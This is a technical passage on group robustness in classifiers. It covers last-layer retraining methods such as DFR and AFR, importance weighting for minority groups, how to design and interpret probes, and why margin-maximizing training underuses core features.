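The version of DFR that reuses training data isolates one requirement of the method. Its balanced set has the same proportions as the usual one, but the feature extractor has already trained on the examples. Kirichenko and colleagues added a third version, in which they left the minority groups out of the first stage of training and used them only to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

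| Benchmark | Validation data | Reused training data | Training data, minority groups left out of the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 80.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 70.1% | 58.0% | 66.5% |

Retraining the last layer on reused training data gave lower accuracy on every benchmark, and a shortage of examples can't explain the gap. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men and its validation set has 182, so the reused set was more than seven times as large, yet accuracy was 7.6 points lower.

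This happens because a network computes different features for minority examples it has trained on than for new ones. During training, it can classify a rare example correctly by memorizing details of that image, so the example's features indicate the right class in a way that doesn't apply to other images. A last layer fitted to such features can rely on those details instead of giving more weight to the bird or the hair. When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds representations along their two main directions of variation, the minority images from the training set were distributed differently from those in the test set, while those from the validation set matched the test set.

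The third version supports this explanation. When the first stage included no blond men, the CelebA network's worst-group accuracy before retraining fell from 46.9% to 21.7%. But retraining the last layer with those same blond men raised it to 89.0%, compared with 80.7% when the network had already trained on them. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy before retraining fell to 8.4%, while accuracy after retraining rose from 58.0% to 66.5%. On these two datasets, rare examples were more useful for setting the last layer's weights than for learning the features. On Waterbirds, there was almost no difference between the second and third versions.

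### Getting by with fewer group labels

DFR needs few group labels compared with group DRO, but finding rare examples can still be laborious. On CelebA, about one in 110 validation photographs shows a blond man. Two methods from 2023 retrain the last layer without group labels for the held-out examples.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, balanced the held-out set by class, which requires only class labels. This often makes the groups more equal in size. In CelebA's training data, 15% of the people are blond and 0.9% are blond men. If blond and non-blond people each make up half of the data, the share of blond men rises to 2.9%, more than three times the original share but still far below the 25% in DFR. If the classes are already equal in size, as in MultiNLI, class balancing changes nothing.

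The other method is automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. It uses the original network's mistakes as a substitute for group labels. Hill and colleagues give the weight of held-out example i in the loss as

ωᵢ = β(yᵢ) exp(−γ pᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) exp(−γ pⱼ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, β(y) is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in class y, and γ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the weights favour mistakes. At γ = 0, the method reduces to class balancing.

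Suppose a class has 95 majority examples, for which the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and 5 minority examples, for which it gives 0.1. At γ = 0, the minority examples have 5% of the total weight. At γ = 3.3, they have 50%, and at γ = 4, about 65%. So the right γ can balance the groups almost perfectly, but a higher one gives the minority examples too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods that train without group labels still use some group labels to tune settings like this one. AFR also needs held-out data, because a network that classifies all its training examples correctly and with high confidence gives them all nearly the same p, and therefore nearly the same weight regardless of group.

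### Where the gain comes from

LaBonte and his coauthors reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set was a random part of the training set, with the same imbalance between groups. They called this a "free lunch" because the two-stage procedure itself seemed to make a classifier more robust. Hill and colleagues, who include LaBonte and Muthukumar, tried to explain the improvement.

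Their initial hypothesis combined two known results about training. One is *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class move toward the class average late in training. In an imbalanced class, majority examples dominate that average, so a last layer trained on collapsed features would fit new minority examples poorly. The features of held-out examples don't collapse, because the network hasn't trained on them. The other result is that, when classes are separable, gradient descent on logistic regression without a penalty slowly approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under certain conditions, this classifier also has the best possible worst-group accuracy. Retraining might therefore help by replacing a boundary fitted to collapsed features with a maximum-margin boundary fitted to features that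 have not collapsed.

To test the first part of the hypothesis, Hill and colleagues measured how much features vary within a class relative to the distance between class averages. Full collapse would bring this measure to zero. Computing it exactly for a ResNet-50 would have needed 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors, which took about 2 megabytes. On all four benchmarks, the measure fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other. The networks therefore showed little sign of the collapse the hypothesis requires.

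This test is somewhat limited because the measurement seems to have used the features before the network averages them over positions. It covered 100,352 numbers per image, which is 2,048 features at 49 positions. The averaged representation that the last layer receives could have collapsed further.

The maximum-margin part failed separately. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution. The margins didn't predict accuracy well either. Hill and colleagues measured each group's margin as the distance from the decision boundary to the group's nearest correctly classified held-out example, then compared it with the group's test accuracy. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, and close to zero on CivilComments.

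They then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out set is more balanced than the training set. They removed examples to vary the *group ratio* (minority group size divided by majority group size) from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes equal in size. To make the comparison fair, they gave the networks without retraining the held-out examples as extra training data. On Waterbirds, for example, one network trained on 80% of the data and had its last layer retrained on the remaining 20%, while the other trained on all of it.

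Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set. When its ratio was lower, retraining reduced worst-group accuracy. Retraining at a given ratio gave about the same accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies, averaged over the group ratios, was 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but weaker on CelebA (0.74) and MultiNLI (0.80). Each coefficient was computed from only a few ratios, so a single unusual run could change it considerably, and one of the five coefficients for CelebA was 0.35. A smaller set of experiments with a Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network, gave the same overall pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA.

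Balancing the held-out groups usually improves worst-group accuracy, but on MultiNLI this accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite other work from 2025 that found the best mix for MultiNLI over-represents the majority groups. Equal groups are therefore a reasonable default for the held-out set, but not always the best choice.

The same explanation accounts for the "free lunch". When Hill and colleagues kept the benchmarks' usual proportions, without balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference. LaBonte and his coauthors had balanced the classes in both stages by showing examples from the smaller class more often. Training the whole network this way can badly lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments, so they were comparing retraining with an unusually weak starting point. On Waterbirds, their held-out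 data came from the validation set, which is much more balanced than the training set.

Retraining the last layer often repaired this kind of damage. On CelebA, a network trained with extra weight on the smaller class had very poor worst-group accuracy. Retraining its last layer on class-balanced data raised that accuracy to the level of the best class-balanced network. In three of the combinations that Hill and colleagues tried on CelebA and CivilComments, the retrained network beat every network without retraining by at least one standard deviation. Group balance alone does not explain this result.

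These results suggest that the gain comes from the held-out data, since two-stage training did not help without better balance. Kirichenko and colleagues' results with reused data suggest that the examples should be new to the network as well as balanced. But Hill and colleagues' experiment also supports the claim that the features were already good. If a network trained on very unbalanced groups needs only a new last layer to match one trained throughout on balanced groups, then the imbalance did little harm to its features. Retraining on balanced examples teaches the last layer which of those features to rely on.

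### How much weight should rare examples get?

DFR balances its data by discarding examples. Keeping them all and giving the rare ones more weight in the loss has often worked less well. On CelebA's validation data, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 67.7% with a version that sampled the rare groups more often, compared with 88.3% for DFR. They also fitted the layer differently in that version and didn't use DFR's averaging, so discarding examples may not account for the whole difference.

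In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) argue that the usual weights are wrong for small datasets. These weights are set by the ratio of the class sizes, so if the rare class makes up 20% of the data, each of its examples counts four times as much as one from the common class. This works best when there are far more examples than features. When there are more features than examples and the data is perfectly separable, the weights don't affect the final classifier. Last-layer retraining often falls between these two cases.

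For this middle range, they analyzed a model with two classes, normally distributed features and squared-error loss. Let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the rare and the common class, and let δ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates is

ρ = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ / (2π₊ − δ).

When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there is one feature for every five examples (δ = 0.2), the conventional weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. As δ approaches 0.4, the required weight grows without limit, and beyond that point no weight can equalize the two classes' error rates. The theory also predicts lower error from weighting than from discarding examples. In the same example, with the class averages 4 standard deviations apart, the predicted error rate in both classes is 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% after discarding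 examples to equalize the class sizes.

In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as a feature. On Waterbirds, 2,048 features and 532 examples give δ = 3.8, far outside the range of the theory, but many features in a trained network are redundant. In tests on CelebA and CIFAR-10, Stromberg and colleagues counted only the independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation, which was 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10. With that count and only 20 retraining examples, their formula gave better weights than the conventional ratio, although it did not exactly match the best weight on CelebA. They balanced classes rather than groups, so the results are only indirect evidence about minority groups.

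In an earlier analysis, *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that conventional weights tend to favor small groups too much. If a group has only 20 examples, giving it half the total weight makes the classifier depend heavily on which 20 they happen to be.

They worked this out for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their baseline value. The best share of the total weight for the smaller group is

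p* = (p_test + η p_train) / (1 + η), with η = σ²(d + 1) / (n Δ² p_train(1 − p_train)),

where p_train and p_test are the group's shares of the training and test data, σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of features, n is the number of examples and Δ is the difference between the groups' baselines. Suppose the group makes up 10% of the training data and 50% of the test data, with nine features and σ² = Δ² = 1. With 10,000 examples, the best share is 49.6%, almost exactly the conventional 50%. With 200 examples, it is only 36%.

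Both analyses show that conventional weights are reliable only with plenty of data, but they support different adjustments because they minimize different errors. Stromberg and colleagues minimize the error of the worse class. In their model, a small sample shifts the boundary against the rare class, so that class needs extra weight. Holstege and colleagues minimize the average error over the test data, and in their regression the extra weight increases random error more than it reduces bias. A developer who cares about the worst group therefore can't simply adopt weights derived for the average, or vice versa.

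For real networks, Holstege and colleagues propose learning the group weights. Their procedure sets aside part of the data, fits the last layer with the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the part set aside. They added it to five existing methods of last-layer retraining, including DFR, on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, 12 showed a statistically significant improvement (at the 10% level) on the measure the weights were meant to optimize. Only five gains exceeded 1 point, and the largest was 5.6 points. Gains were generally larger on Waterbirds, which has the smallest groups. The procedure makes better use of group labels but still requires them. In a later paper on whitening, the same researchers adjust the features instead of the weights.

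### Using the hardest held-out examples

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) goes further than AFR in using a network's mistakes. For each class, the method collects the held-out examples with the highest loss, which form the hard set. It then takes the network's representations of a small, class-balanced sample of training images and treats the numbers in them as adjustable. It fits the last layer to these vectors rather than to the hard set, measures the loss on the hard set, and adjusts the vectors so that the next fit will have a lower loss on it. It then selects a new hard set and repeats. On Waterbirds, 32 adjustable vectors were enough.

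With a ResNet-50, the new method's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds (92.3% for DFR), 89.2% on CelebA (88.3%) and 90.4% on a version of Dominoes (90.0%). The DFR figures come from an earlier paper, and the differences are small. The 0.9-point difference on CelebA amounts to fewer than two of the 180 blond men in the test set. Hill and colleagues predicted that DFR would probably be the upper limit for retraining methods that don't use group labels, and these results are too close to DFR's to contradict that. The new method also uses group labels from the validation set to choose its settings. Mislabelled images are a risk for both this method and AFR because they tend to have a high loss too, and Waterbirds contains some.

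The clearest gain over DFR was on MetaShift, a small dataset of cats and dogs whose test images have backgrounds that don't occur in training. The new method scored 77.2% there and DFR scored 72.8%. The choice of hard examples can't explain this gain, because Yazdan Parast and colleagues set the size of the hard set to 64 images per class and the validation set has only 34 cats and 47 dogs, so the hard set must have included all of them. A more likely reason is that DFR fits its weights directly to those 81 images, whereas the new method fits them to adjusted training examples and uses the 81 images only to guide the adjustment.

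In a separate experiment with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, the researchers generated images from the vectors before and after the adjustment. In the examples they show, waterbirds on water became waterbirds on land, and landbirds on land became landbirds on water. The method had apparently turned common combinations into rare ones, which is another way to make the groups more balanced, even though it was fitted without group labels.

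## Does a successful probe show that the model learned the information?

The new last layer in DFR is a linear probe. Researchers train it on labelled examples from groups of equal size, which were not used to train the original last layer. The probe's success may therefore come partly from those examples and not only from what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it.

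A successful probe does not prove that standard training learns core features despite a spurious correlation. The probe may have learned the task from its own examples, or the network may have had the features before it trained on the biased data. A developer who only wants better predictions for waterbirds on land doesn't need to know where the improvement comes from.

### Giving the probe a meaningless task

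To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a vector. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. They also built a *control task*, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

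A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It could memorize random tags almost as well as it could predict real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy only to 97.2%. Limiting a probe's flexibility can therefore make its results easier to interpret with little loss of accuracy, which is one reason to use linear probes.

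Hewitt and Liang also replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. Individual words were apparently easier to recognize in the untrained network's output, and the probe could use them to guess the part of speech. A probe can therefore reach similar accuracy on two networks by using different information.

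Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best model for the control task simply memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes used a randomly initialized model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not isolate the probe's contribution.

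Memorization is less of a concern for the bird probe, because the test images are new and a probe that memorized random labels for individual images would get only about 50% of them right. But the same species appear in the training and test images, and the Waterbirds label groups birds by species. A closer equivalent of the control task would assign each species to one of two classes at random. If a probe did well on that task too, the network's features would identify species, and the bird probe would have learned from its training labels which species are waterbirds.

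A newer control tests whether a probe relies on a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a language model's internal states at different positions in its reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well by inferring the position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 *AUC* in one model and 0.26 in another. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

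The same control on Waterbirds would shuffle the bird labels among images with the same background. If the four groups are equal in size, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the control probe would score about 50%. Balancing the groups already prevents a probe from succeeding by using the background.

### Usable information

No layer can add information about the label, so "the network learned the bird" can't mean that the representation has more information than the pixels. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a measure that fits the ordinary meaning better. Its example is a set of encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, they contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans, but someone with limited computing power can't extract it. *Usable information* is what a given family of predictors, V, can extract:

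I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing the input X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X. The surprise for one example is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label, so both quantities are in bits.

The toy representation holds s and the product p = c × s, and its four groups are equal in size. Without the input, the best prediction is 50% for each class, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per example. A linear predictor given s and p does no better, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. A predictor that can multiply s by p recovers c exactly, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit. If the predictor family V contains every possible function, the measure becomes Shannon's mutual information, which is also 1 bit here. *Bridging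 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how, in general, a representation that encodes a label in a very nonlinear form can have high total information but little that a simple predictor can use.

*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that usable information, unlike total information, can increase as a network processes an input. A network can therefore be said to have learned a feature during training if the same family of probes can extract more information about it after training than before. Showing this requires probe scores from both the start and the end of training.

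An average over all examples can still hide poor results on a subgroup. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples, which is negative when the predictor would have done better without the input. Suppose the classes are equal in size, the background matches the bird in 95% of images, and a predictor uses only the background. It gives the correct label a probability of 95% on majority images and 5% on minority images. Compared with guessing, it gains 0.93 bits on each majority image and loses 3.3 bits on each minority image, but the average is still a gain of 0.71 bits. Researchers who study subgroups therefore need balanced data or separate figures for each group.

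### What the networks encoded before training on the task

Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to pretrained networks before and after training the networks on each of several benchmarks. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% before this training and 92.9% after. A large ConvNext, a newer type of image network, reached 94% before and 94.3% after. It was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds as classes, so it had already learned from labelled examples to distinguish them.

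A successful probe on Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence that standard training on biased data teaches a network about birds. The ResNet-50 that had never trained on the benchmark reached 88.2% with a new last layer, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured 74.9% for a fully trained one with its own last layer. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

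Other benchmarks give different results. The table shows worst-group accuracy with a new last layer fitted to balanced held-out data. The two image columns are from Kirichenko and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50, and the MultiNLI results are from Izmailov and colleagues, who used the language model BERT.

| How the feature extractor was trained | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
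| Pretraining only | 88.7% | 73.1% | 37.4% |
| The benchmark only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% | 45.4% |
| Pretraining, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% |

Waterbirds has so few training images that a network starting from random weights learned almost nothing usable about birds. CelebA has about 34 times as many, and the network reached 85.0% there without pretraining, even though blond men are rare in the data. The CelebA result is much better evidence for the original claim because the features can't have come from another dataset. On MultiNLI, the model needed both pretraining and training on the dataset itself. BERT's pretrained features were barely better than guessing on the worst group, and training on MultiNLI without pretraining helped little.

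The CelebA result would be stronger with a control that probes a network with random weights, because hair colour is a simple visual property that a probe might partly read even from such a network. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar control for their Dominoes results, but used a network trained only on digits. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) shows why such checks matter for faces. Krug and Stober fitted probes to ImageNet classifiers, which have no classes for age, gender or ethnicity, and found that the features could help distinguish people's ages and, less clearly, gender and some ethnicities.

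Kirichenko and colleagues trained all layers of the ImageNet ResNet-50 on the balanced validation data alone, without the biased training set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. The CelebA result was only 3.9 points below DFR's, even though the balanced set has just 728 photographs. So the objection that much of the accuracy comes from the held-out data has some force when every layer can change. When only the last layer could change, the same network reached 73.1% on CelebA, and the features learned from the biased training set raised that to 88.3%.

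Larger pretrained networks narrow the difference on CelebA too. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.3% with a very large ConvNext, their best result without training the features on CelebA, compared with 92.2% for the best network trained on it.

They also tested two kinds of image that don't look much like ImageNet photographs. In one dataset, networks classify satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, and the groups are regions of the world. In the other, networks detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and many of the positive images show a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. Training on the task improved the probe's worst-group score for every network they tried on these datasets and on CelebA. Pretraining still helped, since a ResNet-50 that started from random weights wasn't competitive on the satellite images.

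The same method can track the spurious feature if the probe is trained to predict that feature instead of the label. On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many of the networks during training. On MultiNLI, the presence of a negation word became easier to decode from BERT, with the probe's worst-group accuracy rising from 69.9% to 83.6%. The gap in accuracy between the spurious feature and the label was largest in a BERT trained on MultiNLI from random weights, where a probe predicted the negation word with 94.9% accuracy and the correct label with only 45.4%.

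### How a probe can miss information

A low probe score can also mislead. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) probed six language models for demographic attributes such as gender and age. When every sentence contained a demographic term, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With a sample of 300 sentences, only 30% of which contained such a term, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same, so the drop came entirely from the data.

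To see why, recall that AUC compares one example from each class. If a share α of the examples carries the signal, both examples carry it in α² of the pairs and only one does in 2α(1 − α) of them. In the remaining (1 − α)², neither does and the probe has to guess. For classes with normally distributed features, the highest possible AUC is

α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where s is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes are far apart, both Φ terms are close to 1, and α = 0.3 gives 0.755. In this model, nonlinear probes can't exceed the limit either, because the examples without the signal contain nothing to find. The measured values are lower than 0.755, probably because the probes had few examples to learn from.

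Hai and Li also calculate how common a weak signal must be for a test to detect it. With n test examples, the smallest detectable share is about

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n),

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable rate of false alarms and the desired chance of detection. For 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, they add up to 2.49. If s = 1, the signal must then be present in about 26% of the inputs with 400 test examples, or about 13% with 1,600. If the share is lower, a probe at chance level is inconclusive, and Hai and Li recommend calling the test "underpowered" rather than the model "unbiased".

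Every Waterbirds image contains a bird, so α is 1 and dilution is not an issue. Dilution could matter for comments or medical images where only some examples in a group show the relevant cue. Small samples affect all the benchmarks. With 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so differences of two or three points between methods may be noise.

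Repeating a probe on new random splits of the same data doesn't solve this. In Hai and Li's simulations with pure noise, treating five such repeats as independent evidence produced false alarms in 22% to 37% of cases, instead of the intended 5%.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the results

Researchers often fit probes to many layers and report the best one. If they use the test data to choose it, the reported accuracy is likely to be too high, because the best probe often scored well on those examples partly by chance. Suppose the probes on 12 layers each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest of the 12 measured accuracies will average about 85%. Errors in real networks are correlated between layers, so the effect is usually smaller. The accuracy of the model's own output is a single measurement, so comparing it with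 the best of 12 can make the probe look more accurate than the model when it isn't.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect of choosing the layer on test data in networks that process recordings of brain activity. Choosing it on validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output only because the layer was chosen on test data. In 11 others, the advantage was real, but the largest (0.202) also appeared in a randomly initialized copy of the network, so it came from the architecture, not pretraining.

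The error can be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that picking the best of 12 layers inflated average accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. DFR avoids the problem because it always uses the representation just before the last layer.

*Legible Failures* (2026) uses a cleaner procedure to study language models that mix up which items in a prompt belong together. It fits the probe on one third of the trials, chooses the layer on another third and reports results on the last 200 trials. It then measures the probe's accuracy only on trials that the model got wrong, so accuracy above the guessing baseline shows information that the model had but didn't use.

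This measure suits subgroup failures, but an accurate model leaves few errors to study. Also, in a two-class task, a probe that guesses at random will correct half of the model's errors but misclassify half of the examples the model got right, so researchers should report both effects for each group.

### Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is decodable. A common way to test whether the model uses the information is to delete the direction the probe found and see whether the model's accuracy drops. If the direction is a vector w of length 1, the test replaces each representation h with h − (h · w)w and runs the rest of the network as usual. Supposedly, a large drop means the model needed the information, and no drop means it didn't.

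*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this deletion often leaves the information in place. For example, if a network stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy, deleting that copy disables the probe but leaves the second copy intact. The model's accuracy then collapses if it reads the first copy and stays the same if it reads the second, but neither result shows whether the model needs y. Jiang checked for remaining copies by fitting a new probe after each deletion. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

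A more thorough method is to repeat the deletion, each time fitting a new probe to what remains and removing its direction, until no linear probe beats chance. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues combined this kind of erasure with a test of the model's behaviour and called the method *amnesic probing*. Jiang used this method and compared the damage with that from random deletions of the same size, since removing many directions can harm a network whatever they encode.

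Repeated deletion showed that the models depended on the information, reversing the conclusions drawn from deleting a single direction. On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction removed at most 4.9% of the small networks' accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random deletions removed at most 4%. In two larger pretrained models, repeated deletion removed 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random deletions.

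Even this test has gaps. In the larger models, the deletions reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, so some readable information remained in the others. Information in a nonlinear form can also survive. In one run, a new linear probe scored 51.4% after the deletions, where guessing would score 50%, yet the network still solved the task. The layer where a probe is most accurate may also differ from the layer where deletion harms the model most. In one 12-layer model that tracked the depth of nested brackets, the probe did best at the last layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

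Another kind of intervention, *activation patching*, copies part of the internal state from one input's run into another's. If the output changes to match the first input, the copied state was sufficient to carry the information. Deletion tests whether the information was necessary, and the two tests can give different results. In one model, Jiang found that patching a layer restored almost all of the correct output, although deleting any single direction there did not worsen the output.

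Intervention studies of subgroup failures should measure class scores as well as accuracy, because a core feature can affect the score without changing the predicted class, as in the toy case.

### What a probe report should state

The table lists the information needed to judge a probe. Its right-hand column gives this information for DFR on CelebA, using results from Kirichenko and colleagues.

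| What to state | DFR on CelebA |
|---|---|
| Property, model and layer | Hair colour, from the 2,048 features before the last layer of a ResNet-50 |
| Type of probe | Linear, with an L1 penalty |
| Data for fitting | 182 held-out photographs from each group, averaged over ten draws |
| Choice of layer and settings | Layer fixed in advance; penalty chosen on validation data |
| Worst-group accuracy on new images | 88.3%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points from the size of the group |
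| The model's own worst-group accuracy | 46.9% |
| The same probe before training on the task | 73.1% |
| Test of use | None |

These figures support the claims that a probe trained on the final features can reach a worst-group accuracy about 41 points higher than the original last layer's, and that training on CelebA accounts for about 15 points of the probe's score. Showing how much the original last layer relies on hair colour would also require an intervention.

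## Why does the output layer underuse features that are present?

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 46.9% with the original last layer and 88.3% with a new one that used the same kind of features. Better weights therefore existed, but standard training didn't find them. With thousands of features, many sets of weights can classify every training example correctly, including the minority ones, so the training data does little to favor the better ones. These sets differ in their accuracy on new minority examples, so the result depends on which set training reaches.

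### The maximum-margin classifier

For an example with features x and label y (+1 or −1), the *margin* of a linear classifier with weights w is y(w · x). It is positive when the prediction is right. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, so margins are comparable only between weight vectors of equal length. The maximum-margin classifier has the largest possible smallest margin for its length. Equivalently, it is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

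minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Logistic regression minimizes the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)), which has no explicit term for the smallest margin. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers this loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, under gradient descent, the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier.

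An example's influence on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−margin). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2 and the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the first example has about 22,000 times as much influence as the second. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of the weights, and training keeps increasing those margins.

Training moves the last layer toward the maximum-margin direction slowly. The distance falls as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps can take until step one million. A real last layer may therefore stay far from the maximum-margin classifier, even though training tends toward it, as Hill and colleagues found. However, Holstege and colleagues show that an ordinary penalty on the squared weights creates the same preference among features, even when the weights never reach that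 classifier.

### Why high-variance features are cheap to use

A feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. If a feature is always +5 or −5, a weight of 0.2 moves the score by 1 and adds 0.04 to the squared length of w. A feature that is always +1 or −1 needs a weight of 1 for the same effect, which adds 1 to the squared length, or 25 times as much.

Holstege and colleagues derive the general rule by *whitening* the features, which means centering them, removing the correlations between them and scaling them to equal variance. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be perpendicular directions of length 1 along which the centered features are uncorrelated, and let λₖ be the variance along uₖ. For every direction with nonzero variance, define

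zₖ = (uₖ · x)/√λₖ and vₖ = √λₖ (uₖ · w).

The square roots cancel in the product, so the score w · x equals Σ vₖzₖ and every margin stays the same. The squared length becomes

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

Each zₖ has variance 1, so vₖ measures how much direction k moves the score. The maximum-margin problem divides the penalty on that movement by the direction's variance, so among classifiers that fit the training data, it favours those that use high-variance directions, whether or not these directions determine the label.

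### A worked example

The synthetic data in the whitening paper have 1,000 training examples, 10% of them in the minority. The core coordinate is close to +1 or −1, and the spurious one is close to +5 or −5. Each example also has a random noise vector with a length of about 20. We can find an approximate solution by hand if we ignore the small variation in the core and spurious coordinates and treat the noise vectors as orthogonal. Weights that fit one example's noise then don't affect the other examples.

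Let a and b be the amounts that the core and spurious coordinates contribute to the score. The core weight is a, which costs a², and the spurious weight is b/5, which costs b²/25. Together they give a majority example a margin of a + b, so its noise must supply the remaining 1 − a − b. A minority example gets a − b, so its noise must supply 1 − a + b. Adding an amount m to one example's margin through a noise vector of length 20 costs m²/400. With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the total to minimize is

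a² + b²/25 + 2.25(1 − a − b)² + 0.25(1 − a + b)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 7a + 4b = 5 and 4a + 5.08b = 4, so a ≈ 0.48 and b ≈ 0.41. Every training example has a margin of 1. The two real features contribute 0.89 of that margin for a majority example but only 0.07 for a minority example, and the example's noise contributes the rest. A new example has new noise, which adds nothing on average, so the mean margin on test data is about 0.89 for the majority and 0.07 for the minority.

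Using the core feature alone (a = 1, b = 0) would also classify every training example correctly, without using the noise. But that solution has a squared length of 1, compared with 0.48 for the solution above. The shorter solution mixes the core and spurious features and memorizes the examples that don't fit.

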